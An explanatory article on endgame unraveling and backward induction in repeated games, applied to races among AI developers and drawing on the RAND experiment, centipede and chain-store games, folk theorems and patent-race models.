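# Endgame unraveling in technology races with a decisive prize

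## Repeated games, races and why the last move matters

Endgame unraveling is the breakdown of cooperation in a repeated interaction whose end the participants can foresee. Rivals often hold back from harming each other because each expects the other to retaliate in a later round. That reason disappears in the last round. Once both expect the last round to go badly, they lose the same reason to hold back in the round before it, and cooperation can break down all the way back to the first round. Game theorists have known this argument since the 1950s, when two of them had colleagues play a repeated game for pennies. It matters again because of races to build powerful technology, above all artificial intelligence, in which the rivals may believe that whoever finishes first takes everything.

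The heads of AI companies have discussed the problem publicly. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), recounts an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. By September Amodei was calling for developers to "pace the frontier" by slowing down so that safety research can catch up. Sam Altman and Elon Musk were among those who voiced support, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026).

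Suppose two developers do reach such an agreement. Each promises to test every new model carefully before building on it, and each can tell within a month whether the other has kept the promise. Both keep it for a year. Then they learn that whoever is ahead at the end of the next month will win the race, and the other will be out. Each may now win by skipping its tests, or lose by testing while its rival skips. The usual penalty for cheating, that the other side would stop testing too, would come only after the race is over. Unless conscience, the law or the fear of an accident stops them, both skip the tests.

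One month remains after this one. So far, each developer has kept testing because a breach would have led the other to abandon its restraint the month after. But both now expect the agreement to fail next month whatever they do today. Careful testing this month can't preserve the other's restraint, so neither developer has a reason to do it.

### The dilemma in one round and in many

The underlying game is the prisoner's dilemma. Two developers each choose between restraint (going at a careful pace) and rushing (cutting safety or breaking an agreement to get ahead). Neither sees the other's choice before making its own. The payoffs below give developer A's score first.

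| | B holds back | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A rushes | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call the four payoffs the *temptation* of rushing alone (T = 5), the *reward* for joint restraint (R = 3), the *punishment* when both rush (P = 1) and the *sucker's payoff* for holding back alone (S = 0). If B holds back, A gets 5 by rushing and 3 by holding back. If B rushes, A gets 1 by rushing and 0 by holding back. Rushing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both rush and get 1 each, although both could have had 3.

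Any payoffs in the order T > R > P > S produce this trap in a single round. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), which models an agreed pause in AI development between two countries, uses illustrative values of 3.2, 2.5, 1.0 and 0.6. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, a 2025 set of tournaments between AI models, uses the familiar 5, 1 and 0. In repeated play, the sizes of the payoffs also matter. With the payoffs in the table, two developers who took turns rushing would each average 2.5 a round, less than the 3 from steady restraint.

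Whether AI developers or governments face these payoffs is in dispute. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents a prisoner's dilemma as the view behind the case for racing to artificial general intelligence, then argues that racing is not in a country's own interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that Katzke and Futerman, and separately Young, consider the race a "trust dilemma" because racing raises the risk of great-power war and of losing control of the technology. This structure, usually called a stag hunt, arises if the danger of rushing alone lowers T below R, say from 5 to 2. A developer that is sure its rival will hold back then prefers to hold back too, so it needs assurance. The remarks by Hassabis and Amodei sound like a stag hunt, but players in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer a world where everyone pauses to one where everyone races. The two games differ in what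 players would do once they were sure that everybody else had paused, and an answer on a conference stage is weak evidence of that.

When both players rush in the prisoner's dilemma, they are at a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Joint restraint is not an equilibrium in a single round, because either player could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by rushing, but it can become one if the game is repeated. In a *repeated game*, players play the same single-round game, the *stage game*, again and again and remember what happened before. A strategy is then a plan for responding to everything the rival might have done, so it can include threats. The simplest such plan is a *trigger strategy*, in which a player holds back until the rival rushes and then rushes in every later round.

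Against a rival with a trigger strategy, a player who rushes now earns 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. Both sides then rush in every later round, so the player earns 1 instead of 3, a loss of 2 each time. The player breaks even if one more round of restraint would certainly have followed, and loses if two would have. The influence of later rounds on a present decision is called the *shadow of the future*. In the last round, no later rounds remain, so the player gains 2 by rushing and loses nothing afterward. The same is true in the second-to-last round if both players already expect to rush in the last one, since they will then earn 1 in the last round whatever they do now.

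A threat works only if the player would carry it out, but a Nash equilibrium can rest on a threat the player would abandon, because it requires strategies to be optimal only along the path that play actually takes. In 1975 the economist Reinhard Selten ruled out such threats with the *subgame perfect equilibrium*, in which no player gains by changing strategy at any point in the game, including points that play never reaches. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) gives the standard result that rushing in every round is the only subgame perfect outcome when the game's length is fixed and known. The proof uses *backward induction*, which solves the last move first and then works back to the beginning.

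In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the length of a round. Between real rivals, a round lasts as long as it takes one side to notice that the other is rushing and respond, which Gan splits into a detection delay and an implementation delay. The *horizon*, the number of rounds left as the rivals see it, therefore depends on monitoring as well as on the time remaining. If a race has a year to run, rivals who can detect and answer a breach in a month have twelve rounds left, while rivals who need a year are already in the last round.

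### What a decisive prize adds

In the plain repeated game, players carry nothing from one round to the next except memory, so a player who scored 0 yesterday faces the same payoff table today. In a technology race, progress accumulates, so a player who rushed yesterday still has an advantage today.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants choose between Safe and Unsafe development in each round. Safe advances them one step, and Unsafe one and a half. The race lasts at least five rounds, after which each round has a 20% chance of being the last. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a follow-up with language models as players, sets the prize at 100. The side that has made more progress takes the whole prize, and a tie splits it. The more often the winner chose Unsafe, the higher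 the chance that a setback wipes out everything the winner earned.

Under these rules, one Unsafe choice opens a lead of half a step. If the rival responds by rushing too, and both keep rushing to the finish, the lead stays at half a step and whoever rushed first takes the prize. A trigger strategy therefore hurts less here than in the plain game. It still forces the leader either to keep rushing, with a growing risk of a setback, or to let the rival draw level. In the last round it can't do even that, because no rounds follow. Suppose, unlike in the experiment, that two tied players knew the last round when it came. Rushing would bring 100 points instead of 50 against a rival that holds back, and 50 instead of 0 against a rival that rushes. Even at the experiment's most dangerous setting, where a player who always rushes faces a 90% chance of a setback, a single Unsafe choice in nine rounds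 carries a chance of about 10%, which is a small deterrent next to a gain of 50 points.

Accumulating capability does not by itself rule out restraint, though. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, capability accumulates but the race has no finish line. Two firms earn profits continuously, with the leader earning more, until a disaster ends profits for both. Either firm can pause and resume at any time. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk of disaster is high enough, their strategy of pacing is an equilibrium and racing at full speed is not. Falling behind in this model does not put a firm out of business, so it can still respond.

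A *decisive prize* removes that response because it goes to one winner and leaves the losers no way to retaliate. Most commercial races don't end like this, since a firm that loses one patent race usually meets the winner again over the next patent. In Gan's model of the pause agreement, by contrast, a breakout that the other country fails to catch in time is final because no later move can punish it. The agreement can therefore hold only while each side still has time to answer a secret advance. Finality raises the stakes of the last round, but more basically, it makes that round the last one, because the game would continue if the loser could still retaliate.

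### The experiment at RAND

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher were mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that worked on military strategy. In January 1950 they had two colleagues, the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams, play a prisoner's dilemma 100 times in a row. The players competed for pennies and communicated only through their moves. Flood and Dresher wanted to know whether people would settle on the equilibrium that John Nash had just defined. Roth (1993) gives the figures in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*. The payoffs favored one player.

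| Total over 100 rounds | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Both defect every time (the equilibrium) | $0.00 | $0.50 |
| Both cooperate every time | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| What the two players earned | $0.40 | $0.65 |

The pair did better than they would have at equilibrium but worse than they would have with full cooperation. Flood and Dresher took this as evidence against Nash's theory and for a rule of thumb by which people "split the difference". Flood proposed this idea in *Some Experimental Games* (1958) as an addition to the usual theory of bargaining.

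Nash read an early draft and disagreed about what the experiment had tested. His comment, which Roth reprints, contains much of the later theory. Nash wrote that the players had played one long game with a hundred moves, not a hundred separate games. Strictly speaking, the only equilibrium of that long game was still to defect every time. But a pair of trigger strategies came very close to being an equilibrium, and would be one if the game had no fixed stopping point. Nash also doubted that anybody could reason properly through a hundred steps. He compared the task to the "Hangman's Paradox", in which a prisoner rules out the last possible day for a surprise execution, then each earlier day, and concludes that it can never take place. Nash therefore expected people to play much as they would in a game with no known end, with "a little flurry of aggressiveness at the end".

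The economist Barkley Rosser (2013) tells a more colourful version. Williams tried to cooperate first, Alchian took a long time to reciprocate, and their cooperation broke down just before the end. Nash was supposedly so upset that the players had not simply defected throughout that he gave up game theory. Rosser's account of the play fits Nash's forecast, but the story about Nash's reaction is hearsay and hard to reconcile with his written comment. There Nash objected that the players had cooperated too little, complaining that they had been inefficient at collecting the rewards and that "one would have thought them more rational."

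The experiment used only one pair of players, who knew each other, so it proves little about people in general. But it separated the question of what perfect reasoning implies when the end is known from the question of what people actually do. Howard Raiffa, who studied the same game independently, ran informal trials around the same time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neither coached nor uncoached subjects played as backward induction prescribes. In 1957 Raiffa and R. Duncan Luce published *Games and Decisions*, the first work to print the name "prisoner's dilemma". The mathematician Albert Tucker had made up the accompanying story about two prisoners for an audience of psychologists. Luce and Raiffa conjectured that reasonable people will cooperate if the game repeats. Lave (1960), in *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, defended the conjecture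 against experiments that had found little cooperation, and attributed the conflicting results to differences in technique.

### Four premises

For a race with a decisive prize to unravel from its last round back to its first, four things have to be true.

1. Both rivals know which round is the last. Nash's trigger strategies fall just short of an equilibrium in a game of exactly one hundred rounds, and become one if the stopping point is open.
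2. In the last round, rushing pays whatever the rival does. It does with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In a stag hunt it does not, and two developers who trust each other can hold back to the very end.
3. Rationality is *common knowledge*: each rival reasons correctly about its own interests, knows that the other does, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. A developer that suspects its rival might keep the agreement even when cheating pays has a reason to keep it a little longer itself.
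4. The prize is final. If the losers can still catch up, retaliate or bargain once somebody has crossed the line, the race goes on, and the supposed last move has a tomorrow after all.

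## The backward-induction argument and its premises

If two developers play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma above and both hold back every time, each earns 3 points a round, or 30 in total. Under backward induction, each earns only 10. The argument starts with round 10. No rounds follow it, so the developers face an ordinary single-round dilemma, and both rush and earn 1 point each.

In round 9, both expect to earn 1 in round 10 whatever they do now. To compare their options over the two rounds, add 1 to every payoff:

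| Rounds 9 and 10 together | B holds back in round 9 | B rushes in round 9 |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back in round 9 | 4, 4 | 1, 6 |
| A rushes in round 9 | 6, 1 | 2, 2 |

Adding the same amount to every payoff leaves the differences between them unchanged. A still gains 2 by rushing if B holds back and 1 if B rushes, so both rush again. In round 8, two rounds of joint rushing lie ahead, so the amount to add is 2. In round 1 it is 9. Joint restraint in that round would lead to a total of 12, rushing alone to 14, holding back alone to 9 and joint rushing to 10. Rushing is still better against either choice, so both developers rush from the first round to the last.

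The result generalizes to any stage game with exactly one Nash equilibrium. Suppose the players repeat such a game a fixed, finite number of times, they see every past move, and the number of rounds is common knowledge. Then the repeated game has exactly one subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the players choose the stage-game equilibrium in every round, after every possible history. This holds however many rounds there are. The result does not cover games with an uncertain end, because the induction then has no agreed last round to start from.

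Allowing threats that nobody would carry out can save restraint in some games, but not in this one. Neyman points out in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that every equilibrium of the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, subgame perfect or not, leads to defection in every round. If two plans include some restraint, there is a last round in which either developer holds back. After that round, both rush and earn 1 each per round. The developer that held back could instead have rushed in that round and all later ones. It would have gained at once, and retaliation could not have pushed it below the 1 per round it was going to get anyway.

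### The chain store and the centipede

Threats matter in a game that Reinhard Selten published in 1978, which Rosenthal (1981) details in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*. A chain store has branches in 20 towns. In each town, one local firm gets a single chance to open a competing shop. These chances come one after another, in public. If a firm enters, the chain can either share the market or start a price war.

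| What happens in a town | Local firm earns | Chain earns |
|---|---|---|
| Firm enters, chain shares the market | 2 | 2 |
| Firm enters, chain starts a price war | 0 | 0 |
| Firm stays out | 1 | 5 |

In the last town, a price war would cost the chain 2 and deter nobody, since no towns remain. The chain therefore shares the market, and the firm, expecting this, enters. In the nineteenth town, the chain can't gain by looking tough, because the last firm will enter anyway. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. All 20 firms enter, and the chain earns 40.

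A real manager would probably fight. A chain that fought the first three entrants and scared off the other 17 would earn 85. In one Nash equilibrium, the chain threatens to fight in every town and nobody enters. Subgame perfection excludes this equilibrium because, if a firm entered anyway, the chain would do better to share the market. Selten's intuition, as Rosenthal recounts it, was that the threat might work until late in the game. Trockel (1986) explains that Selten called this a "paradox" because deterrence is plausible but the formal analysis does not support it. An arms agreement that relies on the threat of retaliation has the same weakness if the injured side would rather not retaliate after a violation.

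Rosenthal's own game lets either player end it by taking the larger share. Game theorists now call it the *centipede*, after the many-legged diagram of its moves. Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, uses the payoffs below, shown for six moves. Ann and Bob take turns, and at each turn the player can stop the game or pass.

| Where the game stops | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Move 1, by Ann | 2 | 1 |
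| Move 2, by Bob | 1 | 4 |
| Move 3, by Ann | 4 | 3 |
| Move 4, by Bob | 3 | 6 |
| Move 5, by Ann | 6 | 5 |
| Move 6, by Bob | 5 | 8 |
| Nobody stops it | 8 | 7 |

At move 6 Bob prefers 8 to 7, so he stops. Ann can foresee this, so at move 5 she stops and takes 6 rather than passing and getting 5. At move 4 Bob prefers 6 to 5, and the same reasoning applies at each earlier move back to move 1, where Ann takes 2 rather than 1. The game ends before Bob moves, and they split 3 points when they could have split 15.

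The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that a repeated prisoner's dilemma becomes a centipede game if the players take turns, joint defection has a payoff of zero, and everyone punishes a single defection forever. The centipede game resembles a race for a decisive prize more closely than the repeated prisoner's dilemma does, because the player who stops the game leaves the other no chance to respond.

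### When the last round can end in two ways

The induction can start because the last round can end in only one way. *Finitely Repeated Games* (Benoit and Krishna, 1985) studies what becomes possible when the last round can end in more than one way. In a hypothetical example, two developers can each hold back, race openly while sharing their safety findings, or race in secret.

| | B holds back | B races openly | B races in secret |
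|---|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 1 |
| A races openly | 5, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 1 |
| A races in secret | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Joint restraint pays 4 each but is not an equilibrium, because either developer could get 5 by racing openly. If both race openly, each gets 3, and neither gains by switching. If both race in secret, each gets only 1, but a developer that gave up secrecy alone would get 0, so neither gains by switching from there either. The game thus has a good equilibrium and a bad one. (In a third equilibrium, both choose at random between open and secret racing. It also pays 1.)

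Suppose the developers play the game twice and plan to hold back in round one, then race openly in round two if both held back, or in secret if either cheated. A developer that follows the plan gets 4 + 3 = 7, while one that cheats in round one gets 5 + 1 = 6. Both therefore hold back in round one, even though they know exactly when the game ends. The threat to race in secret is credible because a developer that expects the other to race in secret does best by doing the same.

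With more rounds, the developers need to give up very little. In a ten-round game, they can hold back nine times and race openly once, for a total of 39 out of a possible 40. Such results are called *folk theorems* because game theorists knew the first of them long before anyone published a proof. Benoit and Krishna proved that, under weak conditions, the average payoffs from perfect equilibria of a long enough game can come as close as one likes to any feasible average payoffs that give each player at least what it could secure for itself.

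The conditions matter because players behave well near the end only if they have something left to lose. In the example, each developer stands to lose 2 points in the last round. Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, worked out how far one can relax this requirement. At first, it can be enough for one player to have different payoffs in different equilibria, if the others can use that player's good behavior to reward or punish a second player, who then also has something to lose, and so on until every player does.

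In the prisoner's dilemma, players cannot enforce earlier restraint by threatening to withhold a better last round, because the game has only one equilibrium. The same is true when two tied rivals compete for a prize of 100 in the last round and each gains more by rushing, whatever the other does. The last round of a race could have two equilibria if the risk of a shared disaster made rushing unattractive when the other side held back, but someone would have to show that the risk is large enough to change the last move.

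A second equilibrium isn't always enough to sustain restraint, either. Suppose one developer cheats in round one of the example. The plan then calls for both to race in secret, which leaves each of them 2 points worse off than racing openly. The cheater could propose ignoring the plan and racing openly, and the other developer would gain by agreeing. If both foresee this in round one, cheating yields 5 + 3 = 8 points and restraint only 7, so restraint fails.

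Benoit and Krishna (1993), in *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games*, asked which equilibria survive when players can reopen the deal like this. They found that, as the game gets longer, the set of surviving average payoffs either shrinks to a single point or becomes a connected part of the efficient frontier, the set of outcomes where nobody can gain without somebody else losing. In the example it shrinks to a point, because rivals who can always talk each other back into the better ending will race openly and get 3 each in every round. Punishment is more likely to survive renegotiation if the wronged firm prefers the ending that punishes its rival. For instance, two firms might have one equilibrium that favors the first and another that favors the second, so that each can punish the other by switching to the equilibrium it prefers and has no reason to switch back.

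### What a surprising move does to the argument

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the last round has only one equilibrium, so any escape from unraveling has to come from another part of the argument. The induction also depends on what the developers believe about each other. In round 10, A needs no beliefs about B, because rushing is better whatever B does. In round 9, A must expect B to rush in round 10 whatever happens in round 9, so A must believe that B will act rationally then. In round 8, A must also believe that B believes the same of A. Each earlier round adds another layer of belief, so a ten-round game requires nine layers and a hundred-round game requires ninety-nine. Assuming common knowledge of rationality provides all of them.

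But the induction also has to cover every possible history, including odd ones. Suppose the two developers have held back for eight rounds. The induction requires each to be sure that the other will rush in round 10, but it is hard to see why either would believe this after the other has passed up eight chances to rush. Rosenthal had already raised this difficulty in 1981. In one of his examples, a player who gets to move at all has "clear evidence" that the opponent is not following any equilibrium strategy, and he asked whether the player should ignore it.

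Ken Binmore, Philip Reny and others developed this doubt into a sustained critique in the late 1980s. Pettit and Sugden (1989), in *The Backward Induction Paradox*, argued that players who share a belief in each other's rationality cannot run the induction. A developer considering holding back in round one has to predict its rival's response, but it can't base that prediction on their shared belief in rationality, because holding back would destroy that belief. Rabinowicz (2000), in *Backward induction in games*, summarizes the critics' charge that the assumptions behind the method are quite implausible, if not incoherent.

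The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri and others argued that a player does better by showing restraint if one "irrational" act of it would make the rival unsure what to expect, and the rival would then find it best to cooperate for most of the game. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the assumptions then seem to imply both that a player should always defect and that the player would do better by not defecting.

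Aumann (1995), in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality*, proved that if the players' rationality is common knowledge at the start of a game, play follows the backward-induction path. The theorem applies to games of *perfect information*, where players move one at a time and see all earlier moves, such as the centipede and chain-store games. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) adds the condition that the game has no relevant ties, which rules out cases where a player's indifference would leave the induction without a unique answer. In Aumann's model, a strategy lists a choice for every point in the game, even points the player is certain never to see. Players are rational if, at every point, they know of no other strategy that would serve them better.

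On this view, the surprising move doesn't count against the theorem, because the theorem covers only cases where common knowledge of rationality holds, and in those cases nobody makes the move. Critics replied that Ann's reason for stopping at once still depends on what Bob would do if she didn't. Aumann thought this argument unsound, but his 1998 paper avoided it for the centipede game with a proof that does not depend on what players would do at points they don't reach.

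The proof can be followed in the table above. Suppose that, under common knowledge of rationality, the game could reach move 5 but go no further. Ann would then stop at move 5 and leave Bob with 5. But Bob would know at move 4 that the game can't go past move 5, so, being rational, he would stop there and get 6. The game therefore couldn't reach move 5, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning rules out every move except the first.

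A similar argument works for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If there were a last round in which a rational developer could still hold back, that developer would know that both would rush in every later round, for 1 point a round. It could secure at least as much by rushing from then on, so it would gain by rushing immediately. The critics can therefore deny that rivals ever have common knowledge of rationality, but they can't really deny that two developers who had it would rush from the start.

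Aumann cautions that his theorem requires knowledge in the sense of absolute certainty. Belief with probability 1 is not enough, because beliefs can turn out to be false. Suppose Bob is convinced that Ann will stop the centipede at move 1, but she passes. He has to form a new view of her, and he might now expect her to pass at move 3 as well. He then passes at move 2, hoping for 6 at move 4. Ann guessed that he would react this way, so she was right to pass. She stops at move 3 and gets 4 instead of the 2 she would have got at move 1. Both players did the best they could given their beliefs, and both may have begun fully convinced that the other was rational.

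In *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games* (1996), the philosopher Robert Stalnaker begins by observing that deliberation involves situations that the person knows will never occur. Players need a policy for revising their beliefs if such a situation arises, and being rational does not commit them to any particular policy. Stalnaker concluded that common knowledge of rationality, even at every point in the game, does not guarantee backward induction.

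A game of three moves shows how Stalnaker and Aumann can both be right. Ann can stop and give both players a payoff of 2. If she passes, Bob can stop and give both 1. If he passes too, Ann chooses between 0 for both and 3 for both. Backward induction leads to 3 each. But suppose Bob would take Ann's passing as a sign of confusion and fear that she might choose 0 at the end. He would then stop the game. Ann knows this, so she stops first and they get 2 each, although she would certainly have chosen 3. This can't happen in Aumann's model, because Bob would still know that Ann will choose well at the end, even if the game reached a point he didn't expect. Stalnaker allows Bob to change his mind about this when Ann surprises him. Belief revision let the players cooperate for longer in the centipede game, but here it prevents them from cooperating at all.

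Binmore later wrote that it had become generally accepted that rational players would not necessarily continue backward induction after someone had departed from it, which was his main claim. One can still justify backward induction by stipulating how players respond to surprises. *Keep "hoping" for rationality* (Baltag, Smets and Zvesper, 2009) does this by defining rationality so that a player can be rational again after others have seen them act irrationally. Players who keep hoping for rationality in this sense treat every departure as a slip and expect sensible play from then on.

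Whether that attitude is reasonable remains in dispute, and the answer seems to depend more on the particular rivals than on logic. If a competitor has run its safety tests for eight months when it could have gained by skipping them, it seems more natural to conclude that it has some reason for testing, and may well test in the ninth month too, than to treat its behavior as eight unrelated mistakes. But a competitor that planned to cheat only in the tenth month would have behaved the same way.

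### Players who fall slightly short of perfection

Rosenthal thought that players should assign a probability to an opponent's next move, as they would to the weather. In his example, every player sometimes makes the worse choice, and does so more often when the difference in payoff is smaller. At the last move of a centipede game, the player gains 1 point by stopping and stops with a probability of 90%. The player before expects 7.3 from passing and 8 from stopping, so the advantage of stopping shrinks to 0.7 and its probability to 78%. One move earlier, the advantage is only about 0.3 and the probability falls to about 64%. Further back, passing becomes the better choice, and the probability of passing reaches 100% before the calculation gets to the first move.

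So a 10% chance of a mistake at the end is enough to produce cooperation at the beginning. Rosenthal admitted that his formula was hard to believe in detail, but the effect requires only that mistakes become more likely as the stakes get smaller, and that the players all know this about each other. He thought it could also explain how a chain store could keep out most of its 20 potential competitors. But in a race for a decisive prize, the stakes at the end are very high, so the last mover would be unlikely to make a mistake and the effect would be weaker.

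In a 1980 paper on firms that collude in a market with a long but limited life, the economist Roy Radner suggested a different relaxation, in which players settle for a strategy that is close to the best available. The result is an *epsilon equilibrium*, in which nobody can gain more than a small amount, epsilon, by switching. If two developers with trigger strategies both hold back for 100 rounds, each earns 300. The best way to cheat is to rush only in the last round, which brings the total to 302. A developer might reasonably decide not to cheat for an average gain of 0.02 per round.

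Nash had made much the same point about the RAND experiment. But the gain from defecting looks small only when compared with the payoffs from the whole game. In the last round, the choice is between 5 and 3, and the gain no longer looks small. That is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the typical outcome as cooperation in all but the last few rounds. Radner's argument also works only if the final temptation stays the same size as the game gets longer. If the last round decides who gets everything, the temptation remains large compared with the small payoffs from earlier rounds, however many there were.

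In *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), Abraham Neyman kept the players strictly selfish and fully informed but limited how complicated their strategies could be. He modeled each player as a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state determines a move, and the rival's move determines the next state. A trigger strategy needs two states, one for holding back and one for rushing forever. Cheating only in the last of ten rounds needs ten states, because the machine has to count the rounds.

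Cooperation is therefore easy to sustain between very simple players. Suppose two developers play ten rounds with machines of at most nine states, and both choose the trigger strategy. A developer could profit from cheating only by holding back for nine rounds and rushing in the tenth, but a nine-state machine can't count that far. Rushing in round 9 would earn 5 + 1 over the last two rounds, the same total as the 3 + 3 from continued restraint. Neither developer gains by switching, so joint restraint through all ten rounds is an equilibrium.

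Neyman's theorem goes well beyond this, because it allows machines with far more states than the game has rounds. The limit on states can be the number of rounds raised to any fixed power. If the game is long enough, it still has an equilibrium, involving some random choices, whose payoffs are as close as one likes to those of full cooperation. In this equilibrium, the players begin with a complicated exchange of moves that each has to remember and respond to correctly, which ties up the states they would need for counting down to the end.

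In his later survey, however, Neyman shows that the old result returns once all the machines are large enough, with the required number of states growing exponentially with the length of the game. He also gives conditions under which cooperation survives when only one of the two players is below that threshold. In a long game, the threshold is very high. The number of possible strategies in a hundred-round prisoner's dilemma is so large that, by Neyman's estimate, writing it down would take more digits than there are letters in all the world's books. But in a race with only three or four rounds left, almost any player can count the rounds to the end.

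Benoit and Krishna's *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (1998) derives many of these results from one central result, including the theorems about finite games, infinite games, near-best responses and doubts about a rival. In each case the players can make the end of the game go well or badly depending on how they behaved earlier, but nothing guarantees that they will. Two developers that rush in every round are also in equilibrium in Radner's and Neyman's versions of the prisoner's dilemma, as are two that race in secret every time in the example with three options. Rivals who expect the worst of each other may therefore fail to cooperate, even where the theory would allow them to cooperate almost to the end.

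## How a race differs from a game repeated a fixed number of times

When a prisoner's dilemma is repeated a fixed number of times, the players can't change when the last round comes. In a race, progress accumulates, so each developer's effort brings the finish closer, and one developer may take the last step alone. Backward induction can still solve such a game, but in the solution one side often gives up and the other continues at a careful pace.

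### A race of a few steps

Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, analyzed two players competing for an indivisible prize that goes to whoever finishes first. Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, works through a small version of their model. Players A and B take turns, and on each turn a player can stay put at no cost, take one step for 1 point, or take two steps for 4. The prize is worth 6.5 points (any value between 6 and 7 gives the same result), and the loser gets nothing back. If both players stay put on consecutive turns, the game ends and nobody wins. Two steps at once cost twice as much as two single steps, so a player without a rival would never take a double step. In this game, a single step represents restraint and a double step represents rushing.

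If both players are within two steps of the finish, whoever moves first wins. If A is two steps away and B is three, B loses no matter who moves first. If A goes first and takes a single step, B can't finish on its next turn, and A finishes on the turn after. If B goes first, it can get no closer than one step from the finish before A takes the last two steps. B therefore saves its points by staying put, and A walks to the finish, spending 2 points.

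This settles the race in which both start three steps away. The first mover takes one step, which leaves it two steps from the finish with its rival still at three, and the rival gives up. Working backward in this way gives the winner from every starting position:

| | A is 1–2 steps away | A is 3–4 steps away | A is 5 steps away | A is 6 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is 1–2 steps away | First mover | B | B | B |
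| B is 3–4 steps away | A | First mover | B | B |
| B is 5 steps away | A | A | First mover | B |
| B is 6 steps away | A | A | A | First mover |

Only one player ever moves. The winner takes a double step only if the two start at similar distances from the prize, and then only on its first turn. If both start four steps away, for instance, the first mover takes two steps at once, after which its rival can no longer win, and then takes the other two one at a time. Harris and Vickers found the same pattern in their fuller model. The winner often behaves exactly as it would without a rival, and competition changes its behavior only in the first stage, if at all. Who wins depends on the starting distances, how much each side values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it makes progress.

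The leader can go slowly because it could still speed up if the other player kept racing. Suppose that both start four steps away and A jumps two, but B also jumps two instead of giving up. A has spent 4 points and must spend 4 more to finish, so it will end 1.5 points down. It should still finish, because stopping would leave it 4 points down. A's threat to speed up is therefore credible, and B gives up because it can work this out in advance.

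A leader that can't rush loses this protection. Osborne sets an exercise in which both players start three steps away, A moves first, and A may never be more than 3 points in debt. That limit allows A three single steps but not a double step. If B answers A's first step with one of its own, both are two steps from the finish. A can then take only one step, and B takes its last two at once and wins. A therefore gives up before it starts, and B wins without having to rush. Without the debt limit, A would have won by taking three single steps, so the ability to rush decides the winner even though neither player rushes in either version. In this model, a developer that binds itself never to cut corners, while its rival stays free to, can lose a race it would otherwise have won.

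### When the follower can catch up

Followers give up early in this race partly because turn-taking lets the leader see and respond to every move. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues asked in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) how large a lead must be before the rival quits. In their simplest model, two firms seek a discovery that either might make at any moment, and a firm's chances grow with the time it has spent on research. The patent would repay the research of one firm but not of both.

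Any head start, however small, is then enough to drive the follower out. The firm that began first always has the better chance of making the discovery. It would also be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against an active rival. From then on it would certainly stay, and the follower would have to leave. The follower can foresee this, so it leaves at once, even though with luck it might have made the discovery first.

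A follower will stay in the race only if it has some prospect of taking the lead, which Fudenberg and colleagues call *leapfrogging*. A good chance of winning from behind is not enough. Leapfrogging can happen if research has stages, because a less experienced firm may get lucky and be first to make a preliminary invention that both need. It can also happen if firms learn of each other's progress only after a delay, because a follower can then speed up its research before the leader reacts.

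Their model of this delay has both firms choose at the same time, in each period, whether to take no steps, one or two. They see each other's choices only when the period is over. As a hypothetical case, let the prize be worth 20, a single step cost 1 and a double step 3. If both cross the line in the same period, the one that got further wins, and a coin toss decides an exact tie. Two firms that are each one step from the finish face these payoffs:

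| | B takes one step | B takes two steps |
|---|---|---|
| A takes one step | 9, 9 | −1, 17 |
| A takes two steps | 17, −1 | 7, 7 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and both firms rush. (Staying put earns 0, which is worse than rushing here.) Firms that are level but further from the finish also rush. If each has six steps left, they rush for three periods, and each spends 9 points on an even chance of winning 20, for an expected gain of 1. Each could have expected 4 if both had gone carefully. But a firm that goes carefully even once while its rival rushes falls a step behind, and in this model a follower's position is worth nothing.

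When the gap is one step, both firms randomize. If the leader is one step from the finish and the follower is two steps away, the leader rushes 70% of the time. The follower gives up 80% of the time and otherwise sprints, hoping the leader moves slowly that turn. A follower two steps behind the leader always gives up, and the leader then slows to the careful pace.

Doubling the prize to 40 does not help a follower two steps behind. But level firms rush from up to twelve steps out instead of six, and a leader one step ahead rushes 85% of the time. Further from the finish, rushing all the way would cost more than half the prize, so even level firms randomize. Fudenberg and colleagues found that such races begin with a burst of research, which on average uses up the profits at stake, and end with one firm left.

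Faster monitoring helps both players cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but in this race it protects the leader. Halving the monitoring delay also halves the lead needed to make a rival quit. As the delay approaches zero, any lead is enough, though firms that are exactly level still compete.

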